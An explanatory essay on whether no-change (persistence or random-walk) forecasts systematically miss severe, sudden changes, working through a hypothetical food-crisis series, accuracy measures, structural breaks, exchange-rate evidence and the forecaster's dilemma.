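# Whether no-change forecasts systematically miss severe, sudden changes

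## What a no-change forecast is, and what counts as severe or sudden

A no-change forecast predicts that the next value of a quantity will equal its latest observed value. Forecasters also call it a persistence, naive or random-walk forecast. For example, it predicts that next month's unemployment rate will be the same as this month's. *WeatherBench* (2020), a benchmark for weather models, describes the weather version as "tomorrow's weather is today's weather". Meteorologists, epidemiologists and economists use such forecasts mainly as a baseline for judging more elaborate methods. No-change forecasts do well when conditions are stable, but they give no warning just before a famine, war or recession. They may therefore miss severe, sudden changes systematically, though "systematically" can mean several things. Forecasts that extend a trend, including trend lines for the capabilities of AI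 systems, may have the same problem.

Each month, an aid agency in a hypothetical district measures the percentage of households that cannot get enough to eat. The agency treats 30% or more as a severe food crisis.

| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual (%) | 10 | 11 | 10 | 12 | 11 | 10 | 11 | 38 | 39 | 40 |
| No-change forecast | – | 10 | 11 | 10 | 12 | 11 | 10 | 11 | 38 | 39 |
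| Error (actual minus forecast) | – | +1 | −1 | +2 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +27 | +1 | +1 |

Up to month 7, the forecast is never off by more than two points. For month 8, the forecast is 11 and the outcome is 38. A month later the forecast is accurate again, because the latest observation now reflects the crisis. Forecasting one month ahead produces only one large error at the start of the crisis, however long the crisis lasts. Forecasts made three months ahead would be badly wrong for months 8, 9 and 10, because the agency would have issued all three before the collapse.

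### The no-change forecast and its relatives

Write y(T) for the latest observation and ŷ(T+h) for the forecast made at that point for h periods ahead, where h is the horizon. The no-change forecast is

ŷ(T+h) = y(T), for every h.

The forecasts made in month 7 for months 8, 9 and 10 are therefore all 11. Several other simple forecasts are easily confused with this one but behave differently after a change.

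The long-run average, which meteorologists call climatology, is the mean of all past observations. In the district, it is 14.1 after month 8, so it misses month 9 by 25 points, while the no-change forecast misses by one. Over longer horizons, an average can be more accurate than the no-change forecast. For temperature about a mile up in the atmosphere three days ahead, *WeatherBench* found a typical error of 4.23 degrees for the no-change forecast, 5.51 for a plain long-run average, and 3.50 for an average taken separately for each week of the year. *Prediction Beyond the Medium Range with an Atmosphere-Ocean Model* (2024) reports that, far enough ahead, the no-change error settles at √2, or about 1.4, times the error of climatology. By then the latest value is unrelated to the outcome, so the no-change error combines two unrelated departures from the average, today's and the future one.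 Climatology's error includes only the future one, so it has half the variance.

A damped forecast starts at the latest value and drifts back towards the average. With ȳ for the average, and following the exponential decay in climpred's *Baseline Forecasts*, the documentation of a software package for checking climate predictions, it is

ŷ(T+h) = ȳ + e^(−αh) × (y(T) − ȳ),

where α sets the speed of the return. Barnston (2010) describes seasonal forecasts that damp sea-surface temperatures outside the tropics in this way, so that a departure from the average shrinks to 37% of its size in three months. At that speed, and with the district's pre-crisis average of 10.7, the forecasts made in month 8 would be 30 for month 9 and 25 for month 10. They are too low here because the crisis lasted. Had it passed quickly, they would have beaten the no-change forecast.

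For quantities that follow a yearly cycle, a same-season-last-year forecast sets next February's value equal to last February's. It suits a region with a hungry season before every harvest, where an ordinary no-change forecast always reflects seasonal changes late.

Trend extrapolation adds a slope. The textbook page *Some simple forecasting methods* uses the average past change:

ŷ(T+h) = y(T) + h × (y(T) − y(1)) / (T − 1).

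In month 7 this gives 11.2 for month 8, so it misses the jump to 38 just as the plain forecast does. In month 8 the average change is (38 − 10)/7 = 4 points a month, and the forecast for month 9 is 42. Other versions use only the most recent growth. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* included both a last-value baseline and one that multiplies the last value by its ratio to the value before it. For the district in month 8, the multiplying rule gives 38 × 38/11, or 131% of households, an impossible result that shows the risk of extending a jump.

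Trend extrapolation is a no-change forecast of the growth rate. Suppose a quantity doubles every year, running 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. The extrapolated next value is 32, but if growth speeds up to a factor of four, the outcome is 64. The growth factors are then 2, 2, 2, 2 and 4, and the forecast of 2 misses the jump just as the district's forecast of 11 missed its 38. If growth instead stops at 16, the forecast of 32 is twice the outcome.

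A claim that a method "beats the baseline" means little unless we know which baseline was used. *Mind the Baseline* compared forecasts from COVID-19 and influenza forecasting projects against ten baselines. For influenza, the share of models that beat the baseline ranged from 10% to 93%, depending on the baseline chosen.

### Severe is one thing, sudden another

A severe outcome lies beyond a stated high threshold, whatever the value before it. A sudden change is large compared with the usual changes over the same interval. In the district, month 8 meets both definitions. The figure rose to 38, above the threshold of 30, and the rise of 27 points was about 23 times the average monthly change until then. Month 10 has the worst figure in the series, but the change from month 9 was not sudden.

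| | Little change from the period before | Sudden change |
|---|---|---|
| **Severe** | Ireland in 1848, in the middle of the famine of 1845–1852. "The same as last year" is correct. | Arizona's West Nile virus outbreak of 2021. "The same as last year" is far too low. |
| **Not severe** | US unemployment during 2019, between 3.5% and 4% every month. "The same as last month" is correct to within a few tenths. | Facebook's share price on 26 July 2018, down 19% in a day. "The same as yesterday" is $41 too high. |

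For most of a long famine, such as Ireland's, a no-change forecast correctly predicts more famine, which people tend to forget when they say that such forecasts miss catastrophes. In Arizona, by contrast, *Evaluating the roles of weather and bird dynamics* (Oshinubi, Covington and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,710 human cases and 127 deaths in 2021, and the largest total ever recorded in Maricopa County, the centre of the outbreak. A no-change forecast for the county from any earlier year would therefore have been too low. Facebook's fall was enormous for a single day, but it left the share price close to where it had begun the year, well short of any sensible threshold for ruin.

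Whether a change looks sudden also depends on how often it is measured. A food crisis that builds over six months appears as a jump in yearly data but as a gradual rise in weekly data, so a no-change forecast updated every week would track it with small errors.

More complex methods can also miss sudden changes. *A Quantitative Evaluation of COVID-19 Epidemiological Models* examined 39 models' forecasts of weekly cases and found that the models failed to capture the abrupt changes of early July and mid-November 2020.

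### From a single value to a spread

The no-change forecasts described so far are point forecasts, which give a single value. A no-change forecast can also be probabilistic, giving a probability for every possible value. *Naive forecast*, from the election-forecasting project PollyVote, says that forecasters may choose a no-change model because they expect stability or because they cannot tell in which direction the change will go. A forecaster who cannot tell the direction can centre the forecast on the latest value and still expect a large move.

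Forecasters can use past changes to estimate the width of the interval around a no-change forecast. The simplest method assumes that changes are independent and normally distributed. The forecast for h periods ahead is then a normal distribution centred on y(T) with variance hσ², where σ² is the variance of one-period changes. *The forecasters’ toolbox*, a set of course slides from the University of New Mexico, applies this method to Facebook's share price in 2018. With a last price of $176 and a daily variance of 21, the 95% interval for the next day runs from about $167 to $185, and the variance for two days ahead is 42.

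A second method draws from past changes instead of a normal curve. *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (2026), a study of epidemic forecasting, collects all past weekly changes and adds the opposite of each, so that the pool leans neither up nor down. It then draws changes from the pool at random and adds them to the latest value, one week after another. Ten thousand such paths make up the forecast. In the district at month 7, the changes so far are +1, −1, +2, −1, −1 and +1. With their opposites, the pool holds twelve numbers: five of +1, five of −1, one +2 and one −2. The forecast for month 8 is therefore 10 or 12 with a probability of 5/12 each, and 9 or 13 with a probability of 1/12 each. A severe outcome has zero probability, because a single draw cannot produce a move larger than any in the pool. After month 8 the pool also holds a +27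 and a −27, so the same method gives 65 and 11 a probability of 1/14 each in month 9.

*Report the Floor* (Manokhin, 2026) uses a third construction: the latest value plus or minus a high quantile of past absolute changes. With n past changes and a target of 95%, the half-width is the absolute change at position 0.95 × (n + 1), rounded up, when they are sorted from smallest to largest. The district has only six changes by month 7, but the formula gives position seven, so the interval is infinitely wide. This is awkward for an aid agency, but it accurately reflects that six quiet months cannot support a statement about what happens one time in twenty.

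Manokhin's intervals, with a target of 95%, contained 91% of outcomes one step ahead across 2,217 real series. They do not widen with the horizon, and they contain a smaller share of outcomes further ahead. The 90% intervals in *A systematic comparison* contained 79% of weekly COVID-19 deaths in London's first wave and under 60% of outcomes in two simulated epidemics. This is probably because epidemics rise for weeks on end, while the method draws each week's change independently of the last. Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, gives a more general reason why intervals of all kinds tend to be too narrow: methods often forecast new data less accurately than their fit to old data would suggest.

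### Measures of accuracy

Six measures recur in the forecasting literature. The first four lines of the table show scores for the nine point forecasts for the district. The last two show scores for a different forecast for month 8, which assigns a 90% probability to a value of 11 and a 10% probability to 38.

| Measure | What it measures | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | Average size of the errors, ignoring sign | (1+1+2+1+1+1+27+1+1)/9 = 4 |
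| Mean squared error | Average of the squared errors | (1+1+4+1+1+1+729+1+1)/9 = 82.2 |
| Hit rate | Share of severe periods for which the forecast was severe | Months 9 and 10, out of 8, 9 and 10: 2/3 |
| False alarms | Severe forecasts followed by outcomes that are not severe | 0 of 2 warnings |
| Brier score | Squared gap between the probability of an event and what happened (1 if it occurred, 0 if not), averaged over forecasts | (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 |
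| Continuous ranked probability score | Squared gap between the forecast's cumulative probabilities and the outcome, added up over all values | 0.9² × (38 − 11) = 21.9 |

Lower is better for every measure except the hit rate. The collapse in month 8 accounts for three quarters of the absolute error and more than 98% of the squared error, so its weight depends on the measure chosen. For a point forecast, the continuous ranked probability score equals the absolute error, so single values and spreads can be compared on the same scale. In month 8, a flat forecast of 11 scores 27, and the forecast with a 10% chance of collapse scores 21.9. In a quiet month with an outcome of 11, including that 10% chance adds 0.1² × 27, or 0.27, to the score.

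A no-change forecast produces a false alarm when a crisis ends. If the district recovered to 15% in month 11, the forecast for that month would still be 40%, so one of its three warnings would be false.

A no-change forecast can score well and still fail to warn of a sudden change. If each forecast here counts as a certain yes or no on whether the month will be severe, one in nine is wrong, for a Brier score of 0.11 (lower is better). A forecaster who somehow knew that a third of the months would be severe, and gave a probability of one third every time, would do worse, at 0.22. The no-change forecast also has a hit rate of two thirds and no false alarms, but it gave the agency no warning, because the one month it got wrong was the first severe one.

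### Onsets

The agency wanted to forecast the onset, the first month in which the series crosses from below the threshold to above it. If c is the threshold, an onset in the next period means that y(T) is below c and y(T+1) is at or above it. The point no-change forecast is y(T), which is below c, so it would miss every onset in any record. *Analog forecasting of extreme-causing weather patterns using deep learning* (2019) left persistence out of its comparisons because, by definition, no temperature extreme occurs in the five days before an onset. No-change forecasts also fail on scores for direction. Rieger, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *On the assessment of the ability of measurements, nowcasts, and forecasts*, define the predicted change as the forecast minus the last known value and count how often its sign matches that of the real change. For a no-change forecast the predicted change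 is always zero, so it never matches, while a coin toss would match about half the time.

A no-change forecast misses an onset however small the change is. A district that rises from 29% to 31% has an onset too, and the forecast misses it with an error of only two points. This follows from the definitions alone, so no famine or war could refute it. Evidence could, however, show whether anything known in month 7 justified a forecast higher than 11, or a probability of collapse above zero.

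## Why no-change forecasts are hard to beat on average

Onsets are rare, so a forecast can miss all of them and still have a low average error. In other periods, no-change forecasts are helped by the fact that in many records, values move slowly, scales are coarse, or most entries are zero. After a lasting change, a no-change forecast also starts from the new level, while a fitted model may still reflect the old one.

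### Slow-moving series

Take a stationary series, meaning one that fluctuates around a fixed average μ with a fixed variance s², and let r be the correlation between neighbouring values. The error of a no-change forecast is y(T+1) − y(T). Both values have variance s² and their covariance is rs², so the mean squared error is

s² + s² − 2rs² = 2s²(1 − r).

The best linear forecast from the latest value is a damped one, μ + r(y(T) − μ). Its mean squared error is

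s² − 2r²s² + r²s² = s²(1 − r²) = s²(1 − r)(1 + r).

Dividing the first result by the second gives a ratio of 2/(1 + r). With s² = 100, the errors are:

| Correlation r | No-change | Best linear forecast | Long-run average | No-change ÷ best linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 100 | 100 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 75 | 100 | 1.33 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 19 | 100 | 1.05 |
| 0.99 | 2 | 1.99 | 100 | 1.01 |

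At r = 0.9, the no-change forecast's squared error is only 5% larger, and its typical miss is less than 3% larger. Below r = 0.5, even forecasting the long-run average is more accurate.

The 5% advantage also assumes that the forecaster knows μ and r exactly. Using a weight k in place of r adds s²(k − r)² to the squared error. If the true correlation is 0.9 and the forecaster estimates 0.8, the squared error rises from 19 to 20, which eliminates the advantage. With 20 observations, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.1, so errors of that size are common. Misjudging the average by one standard deviation, here 10 points, also adds 1 to the squared error.

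*Random walk forecasts of stationary processes have low bias*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, shows that no-change errors on a stationary series also nearly cancel out over time. For forecasts one step ahead, the errors add up to the last value minus the first, because everything in between cancels. If a series keeps returning to its average, that difference stays small while the number of forecasts grows, so the average error shrinks.

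### Random walks and market prices

In a random walk, each value equals the previous one plus a change that averages zero and that nobody can predict from the past. If the changes have variance σ², forecasting the next value as the latest value, y(T), plus an adjustment g gives an expected squared error of σ² + g². This error is smallest when g is zero, so no-change is the best possible forecast by this measure.

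Prices in large financial markets come close to this. Traders act on public information as soon as it appears, so only fresh news moves the price. In 1983 the economists Richard Meese and Kenneth Rogoff tested models that explain exchange rates using fundamentals such as money supplies and interest rates. The random walk did better at horizons of one to twelve months, even though, as *Bitcoin's Power Law* (2026) recounts, the models were given the actual future values of their explanatory variables.

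Machine learning has mostly failed to overturn that result. *Mind the naive forecast!* (2025) tested eight methods, from classical time-series models to neural networks, on two popular datasets of exchange rates and share prices, and none consistently beat no-change. *Deep Learning Forecasting of the U.S. Aggregate Bond Index* (2026) found that a neural network forecast the level of a US bond index with a mean absolute error of 0.216, compared with 0.213 for no-change. In *Forecasting Intraday USD/CAD Exchange Rate with News-Derived Monetary-Policy Signals* (2026), no-change explained more of the variance in the rate between the US and Canadian dollars than the best models, which explained 84% to 92%. For bitcoin, the review *Bitcoin Price Prediction* (2026) describes a test in which simple baselines beat every complex model at horizons of 1, 7 and 30 days. But it also reports that autoregressive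 models, which predict a series from its own past values, beat the random walk for some of 13 cryptocurrencies.

Volatility does not obviously help forecasting models beat no-change forecasts. *Movement-Prediction-Adjusted Naïve Forecast* (2024) cites a finding by the economist Imad Moosa that as financial series become more volatile, the models' errors grow faster than those of no-change forecasts.

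Some reported wins over no-change come from comparing a model with a weak version of it. A no-change forecast of next month's average exchange rate can repeat either last month's average or the rate on the last day of the month. If the daily rate is a random walk, the last-day version has a mean squared error 44% lower than the average version, according to *Forecasts of Period-average Exchange Rates* (2025), a Reserve Bank of Australia paper. Last month's average includes rates that are weeks old, so a model that uses the last day's rate will beat it even when future changes are completely unpredictable.

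*Forecasts of Period-average Exchange Rates* compared models with both versions of the no-change forecast, one month ahead, across 83 countries. For ordinary rates between two currencies, the models significantly beat last month's average in up to 80% of countries, but they beat the last-day rate in fewer than 5%. The models did better on real effective exchange rates, which average over a country's trading partners and adjust for price levels, beating the last-day benchmark in up to 56% of countries.

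Agyekum, Agyemang and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning and the Random Walk Puzzle*, also forecast monthly averages, here for the US–Canadian exchange rate over 18 months. Their benchmark was the previous month's average. Four ensemble models, which combine many decision trees, did not significantly beat it. Linear regression did in a test of squared errors, but no model had a lower average percentage error than the no-change forecast. Because the benchmark was a monthly average, the linear regression result is weak evidence that anyone can predict the exchange rate.

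*AI and Exchange Rate Predictability* (Izadyar, 2026) offers better evidence against a pure random walk. Izadyar used GPT-4o to classify about 175,000 economic data releases from 1996 to 2024 as good, bad or neutral for a currency. A strategy of buying the two currencies with the best recent news and selling the two with the worst had an annual Sharpe ratio (average excess return divided by its standard deviation) above 0.7. The classifications might reflect currency movements in GPT-4o's training data, but Izadyar ran four checks for this and found no sign of it.

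Such a strategy can be profitable even though no-change is very hard to beat on accuracy. A yearly ratio of 0.7 is about 0.2 a month, so the portfolio's expected monthly gain is a fifth of a standard deviation. A forecast of zero gain has a squared error only about 4% higher than a forecast of that expected gain (0.2² = 0.04). In a short test of forecast accuracy, that difference would be hard to tell from luck.

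In *Mind the naive forecast!*, many of the methods that failed to beat no-change on exchange rates and share prices significantly beat it on macroeconomic price indices. This is probably because such indices rise in most months, so a model that extends the recent rise gets the direction right. The strength of no-change depends on the series, and results from currency markets are weak evidence of how well it forecasts consumer prices or hunger. No-change is a sensible minimum standard for forecasts of market prices, and *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* (2026) uses it as one for the S&P 500 share index.

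### Graded scales

Analysts often grade conditions in steps. Food-security agencies, for example, use a five-phase scale that ends in famine. Suppose, for illustration, that between two assessments 80% of areas stay in their phase, 18% move by one phase and 2% move by two. A no-change forecast is then exactly right for 80% of areas, and its average error is 0.18 + 2 × 0.02 = 0.22 phases.

To beat no-change's score of 80, a model has to predict more real moves than false ones, because each correct prediction of a move gains a hit and each move predicted for a stable area loses one. Suppose a model predicts 20 moves, of which 10 are right and 10 are in stable areas. It is correct for 70 stable areas and 10 moving ones, so it also scores 80. An aid agency would still much prefer this model, since it identifies half the areas that move and no-change identifies none.

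The same arithmetic explains why no-change forecasts have small errors when conditions worsen mildly. An area that goes from phase 2 to phase 3 produces an error of one phase, and the next forecast starts from phase 3. A change from phase 2 to phase 4 produces an error of two phases, but changes that large occur in only 2 areas in 100, so they add just 0.04 to the average error, however much they matter to the people who live there.

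### Records that are mostly zeros

In data on conflict deaths, most districts have no deaths in most months, so the median is zero. The median has the lowest mean absolute error of any constant forecast, while the mean has the lowest mean squared error.

In a hypothetical 100-month period, 90 months have no deaths and 10 have 50 deaths each, for an average of 5 deaths a month. The ten deadly months could be scattered, each with quiet months on both sides, or they could form a single ten-month war.

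| Forecast | Absolute error, scattered | Squared error, scattered | Absolute error, one war | Squared error, one war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 5 | 250 | 5 | 250 |
| Always 5 | 9 | 225 | 9 | 225 |
| No-change | 10 | 500 | 1 | 50 |

A no-change forecast does badly when violence is scattered, because it misses each deadly month and then predicts another that does not come. When the violence forms one war, the forecast is wrong only at the start and the end. Real wars usually last longer than a month, so a no-change forecast of deaths is much more accurate than a forecast of zero.

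Forecasts that warn of violence also add error in the many months with no deaths. A forecaster who knows only that each month has a 10% chance of 50 deaths and a 90% chance of none might reasonably forecast the average, 5. Their average absolute error would be 9, against 5 for a forecaster who always predicts zero. Zero remains the best forecast on this measure until the risk reaches 50%. Absolute error therefore favours forecasts of peace over accurate warnings of a smaller risk. Squared error favours the average, though only modestly in this example (225 against 250).

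### Recovery after a break

A break is a lasting change in the level or growth rate of the process that generates a series. In the late 1990s, the economists Michael Clements and David Hendry built a theory of forecasting around breaks. *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks* (Castle, Clements and Hendry, 2016) explains that the theory assumes every model is wrong in many ways and economies occasionally shift abruptly. Under stable conditions, a flawed model still forecasts about as well as its past fit suggests. Large, repeated forecast failures come mainly from shifts in the average, which can make even a model that described the past perfectly forecast badly.

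The best linear forecast from earlier shows how. Suppose the average moves from μ to μ + d, and the forecaster keeps using the old one. The next value will on average be μ + d + r(y(T) − μ − d). The model predicts μ + r(y(T) − μ). The difference is

d − rd = (1 − r)d,

and it recurs in every period until someone re-estimates the model. With r = 0.8 and d = 10, the model is 2 points too low each time. The damped forecast for the aid agency's district was too low for the same reason.

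How quickly no-change recovers depends on how the shift arrives. The series may jump to its new level at once, or it may close a fifth of the remaining gap in each period. Leaving out random noise, the errors are:

| Period after the break | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate jump: old model | 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Immediate jump: no-change | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
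| Gradual move: old model | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Gradual move: no-change | 2 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Both forecasts miss the break itself by the same amount, so the advantage of no-change begins only afterwards.

When the series is noisy, no-change loses some accuracy by adapting, because it carries every random fluctuation into the next forecast. Once the series has settled at its new level, the squared error of no-change is 2s²(1 − r), and that of the old model is s²(1 − r²) + (1 − r)²d². The first minus the second is (1 − r)²(s² − d²), so no-change has the smaller error exactly when the shift d is larger than the series' ordinary standard deviation s. Castle and colleagues compare such adaptive methods to insurance, because they are less accurate in normal times but more accurate after a break.

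Castle and colleagues tested this on the annual growth of the British economy from early 2008 to mid-2011, a period that includes the deep recession of 2008–2009. An autoregression forecast growth 1.13 percentage points too high on average. A forecast that growth would stay at its latest rate, which extrapolates the trend in output, was only 0.11 points too high. Yet their typical errors (the square root of the mean squared error) were almost equal, at 1.65 and 1.61 points. For quarterly growth, the no-change forecast's typical error was 29% lower than the autoregression's. Adding the model's latest error to each autoregression forecast as a correction beat both methods for annual growth, with a typical error of 0.98 points. A forecaster can thus keep the model and still recover quickly after a sudden change, as no-change forecasts do.

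For British unemployment in 2009–2014, the best fitted model beat the no-change forecast, with a typical error of 0.79 points against 1.00. Unemployment rose far less than the fall in output would have suggested, and the series showed no clear break. Six yearly forecasts are thin evidence, but the result fits the idea that no-change forecasts protect against shifts and lose some accuracy when none occurs. In 1944–1949, when unemployment did shift, no-change was one of the two best methods.

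Unlike a lasting break, a temporary shock makes no-change forecasts less competitive. In *Robust approaches to forecasting*, Castle and Clements consider one-off impulses and errors in measuring the latest value alongside lasting shifts. If a faulty survey puts one month's figure 10 points too high, no-change misses that month by 10 points and the next by 10 in the other direction. Franses (2019) argues that the IMA(1,1) model is often a better benchmark than the random walk. Its forecast is in effect a weighted average of past values, usually with the most weight on the latest, so a single bad reading distorts it less.

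### Strong seasons, steady trends and long horizons

No-change is a poor choice when the coming change is predictable. Suppose hunger in a farming region swings smoothly between 10% and 30% of households every year. A no-change forecast is off by up to 5 points one month ahead and up to 20 points six months ahead. A forecast that repeats the value from the same time last year has no error. This is the best possible forecast when each value equals the one a full cycle earlier plus random noise, according to *Low-hanging fruit*, a chapter of an online forecasting textbook. Other simple methods also do well on seasonal data. Saqur, Bergmeir and colleagues (2026), in *Seeking SOTA*, report that on a standard benchmark of hourly electricity-transformer data, a plain autoregression had a squared error of 0.358, compared with 0.361 for a neural network published in 2025.

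If a random walk drifts upwards by b per period, a no-change forecast is too low on average by b one period ahead and by hb after h periods. Estimating the drift from n past changes adds an error with variance σ²/n, where σ is the standard deviation of the changes, so including the drift helps on average only if b is larger than σ/√n. With five years of monthly data, the drift has to exceed about 13% of the standard deviation of monthly changes. Nau, in *Notes on the random walk model*, warns that the estimate is very sensitive to how much history the forecaster uses.

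Akgün, Pirotte and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Clustered Equal Predictive Ability with Unknown Clusters*, compared no-change forecasts with an autoregression for 86 currencies against the dollar between 2004 and 2023. No-change was slightly more accurate for a group of 68, including the euro, the yen and sterling. It was less accurate for the other 18, many of which lost value steadily, in some cases under a managed exchange rate. For Nicaragua's currency, the disadvantage of no-change in squared error was about 500 times its average advantage in the group of 68. As a result, the autoregression was clearly more accurate on average across all 86 currencies, even though no-change did better for most of them.

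When a series tends to return to its average, no-change forecasts do relatively worse at longer horizons. If the correlation between values h periods apart is r^h, the error ratio becomes 2/(1 + r^h). At r = 0.9, no-change is 5% worse than the best linear forecast one month ahead, 31% worse after six months and 56% worse after a year. From the seventh month on, even the long-run average is more accurate than no-change. A random walk without drift has no average to return to, so the latest value remains the best forecast at any horizon. Saqur and colleagues recount that the networks in a series of deep-learning papers forecast daily exchange rates up to two years ahead but were compared only with one another, and that a naive forecast outperformed them all.

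## In what sense the misses on severe outcomes are systematic

The usual argument that no-change forecasts underestimate severe outcomes relies on the premise that severe outcomes follow large moves, but many do not. In the hypothetical district, only the first of the three severe months came after a jump, and an onset can also be a small step over the threshold. The argument's other premise, that a no-change forecast predicts no move, is true by definition.

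The share of severe outcomes that directly follow another severe outcome depends on how strongly neighbouring values are correlated. For example, in a stationary series with normally distributed values, a value might count as severe if it is more than two standard deviations above the average. If neighbouring values have a correlation of 0.9, about 59% of severe values directly follow another. At a correlation of 0.5, only about 18% do.

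The argument therefore shows only that a no-change forecast is too low whenever a series rises to a severe level. Whether this is a systematic failure depends on what "systematic" means.

### Three readings of the claim

Calling the misses systematic could mean that a no-change forecast misses every onset of a severe outcome. This is true by construction, but it is also true of some better forecasts. In the series with a correlation of 0.9, the best forecast is 0.9 times the latest value, with both measured from the average. If the latest value is below the severe threshold, this forecast is too, so it also misses every onset.

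"Systematic" could mean that no-change forecasts are biased, meaning too low on average over all cases. They are not biased where rises and falls balance, because the errors add up to the last value minus the first. In the district, the errors add up to 30 over nine forecasts, an average of 3.3 points too low, but only because the record ends during the crisis. If the figure fell back to 10% in month 11, that month's error would be −30 and the average would be zero. The forecasts are biased in a series that trends upwards, in quiet periods as well as severe ones.

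Finally, "systematic" could mean that no-change does worse on severe cases than some other forecast available at the time. This is the reading that matters to anyone choosing a method, and only evidence can settle it. Listing the disasters and looking up what had been forecast gives the wrong answer, even though it is the obvious way to gather that evidence.

### The forecaster's dilemma

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) explains that if people check forecasts only after a catastrophe, "always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy", and a careful forecaster looks incompetent. One of its examples is the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy, which killed 309 people. In 2012, a court convicted six scientists and a government official of involuntary manslaughter in a case about the failure to warn the public. Italy's supreme court acquitted the scientists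 in 2015.

Their simulation isolates the problem. Each outcome is the sum of a part that a forecaster could know, with variance 1/3, and pure luck, with variance 2/3. Both parts are normal with mean zero. Three forecasters predict 10,000 such outcomes:

- The "perfect" forecaster knows the first part and forecasts exactly that, which is the best anyone can do without foreseeing luck.
- The "unconditional" forecaster knows only the long-run average and always forecasts zero.
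- The "extremist" knows as much as the perfect forecaster but adds 2.5 to every forecast.

| Forecaster | Mean squared error, all cases | Mean squared error, top 5% of outcomes | Mean absolute error, all cases | Mean absolute error, top 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Unconditional | 0.99 | 4.30 | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 | 2.51 | 1.16 |

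Over all cases, the extremist's squared error is about ten times the perfect forecaster's, but on the top 5% of outcomes the extremist ranks first. Those outcomes average about 2.1, mostly because of luck. The predictable part averages only 0.7, so the perfect forecasts are about 1.4 too low. The extremist's forecasts average 3.2, which is about 1.1 too high and slightly closer. The extremist's method is no better suited to extremes. Selecting the highest outcomes selects cases in which luck raised the outcome, and this favors a forecast that is always too high.

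The effect depends on how predictable the outcomes are. When Lerch and colleagues made the random part of the outcome small compared with the predictable part, the perfect forecaster also scored best on the extreme cases. Judging forecasts by disasters is therefore most misleading when outcomes are hard to predict. Lerch and colleagues suggest economic forecasting and seismology as examples.

They found the same reversal in real data, using four models' forecasts of quarterly US economic growth from 1985 to 2011. Over all quarters, an autoregression whose coefficients and volatility could change over time was the most accurate. When they scored only the quarters with growth below 0.1%, about a tenth of the total, a plain autoregression with fixed volatility ranked first. Scoring only the quarters with high inflation gave the absurd result that all four models seemed to forecast inflation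 better a year ahead than for the current quarter.

Denrell and Fang (2010) argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that correctly predicting an extreme event may be a sign of poor judgement. They base this on a formal model, two laboratory experiments and the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economic forecasters. Lerch and colleagues recount that, in the survey data, forecasters who did better on the extreme cases tended to do worse overall. NYU Stern's summary of the research, *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, explains that extreme outcomes are rare, so people who weigh all the information seldom predict them, while people who overreact to signals predict them often and are occasionally right.

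### Why a better forecast underestimates extremes by more

Suppose a stationary series is normal with mean zero, variance one and correlation r between neighbouring values. If X is the latest value and Y is the next one, the no-change forecast of Y is X, and the best forecast of Y's mean is rX.

Now look back from an outcome, as people do after a disaster. Among all cases in which Y turned out to be y, the average of X is ry. The relationship between neighbours is the same in both directions, so the value before an extreme is on average closer to the mean, just as the value after it is. Hence, given an outcome of y,

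average no-change forecast = ry,

average best forecast = r × ry = r²y.

With r = 0.9 and an outcome of 3, the earlier no-change forecasts average 2.7, which is 0.30 too low, and the best forecasts average 2.43, which is 0.57 too low. In general, for an outcome y, the average shortfalls are (1 − r)y and (1 − r²)y, so the best forecast's shortfall is 1 + r times as large. A reviewer who looked only at disasters would therefore conclude that the better method was nearly twice as inaccurate.

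The next table compares the two at r = 0.9, again with two standard deviations as the threshold for a severe outcome. It shows the counts expected in 10,000 periods, 228 of which have a severe outcome.

| | No-change | Best mean forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Average forecast before an outcome of 3 | 2.70 | 2.43 |
| Mean squared error, all cases | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Mean squared error, severe outcomes only | 0.25 | 0.36 |
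| Severe forecasts issued | 228 | 131 |
| Severe forecasts that were right | 134 | 95 |
| Severe forecasts that were false alarms | 94 | 36 |
| Severe outcomes missed | 94 | 133 |

No-change forecasts severe values the right number of times, because its forecasts are the series moved one period later. This delay means that each severe spell begins with a miss and ends with a false alarm, so both counts are 94. After a peak, no-change forecasts are too high. When the latest value is 3, for example, the next one averages 2.7. The best forecast shrinks every value towards the mean, so it avoids many of those false alarms, but it misses 39 continuations as well as the 94 onsets.

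The result holds far beyond this series. Lee and Chen (2026), in *Outcome-Calibrated Regression and Predicted Outcome-Based Inference*, show that for any least-squares regression, the predictions for cases with outcome y average

mean + R² × (y − mean),

where R² is the share of the variance that the regression explains. If a model explains half the variance in hunger between districts, its predictions for districts 20 points above the average will be only 10 points above it. In the series above, R² is r², which gives r²y again.

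Forecasters can remove this shortfall only by predicting more extreme values than they should expect, which makes their forecasts less accurate. Lee and Chen propose a regression that forces predictions to match outcomes on average at every level of the outcome. They designed it for studies that use predictions, such as a person's age estimated from brain scans, in a further analysis. Applied to the series here, it would forecast X/r. After a value of 3 it would predict 3.33, although the next value averages 2.7, and its mean squared error would be 0.23, worse than that of no-change.

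Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969), in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*, made a related point about changes. The actual change is the predicted change plus the error. If a forecaster has used the available information well, the error is unrelated to the prediction, so the variances add:

variance of actual changes = variance of predicted changes + variance of errors.

Predicted changes must therefore vary less than actual ones. At r = 0.9, actual changes have a variance of 0.20, of which predicted changes account for 0.01 and forecast errors for 0.19. Even the best forecast is almost a no-change forecast, because it predicts changes with a typical size of 0.1 when actual changes have a typical size of about 0.45.

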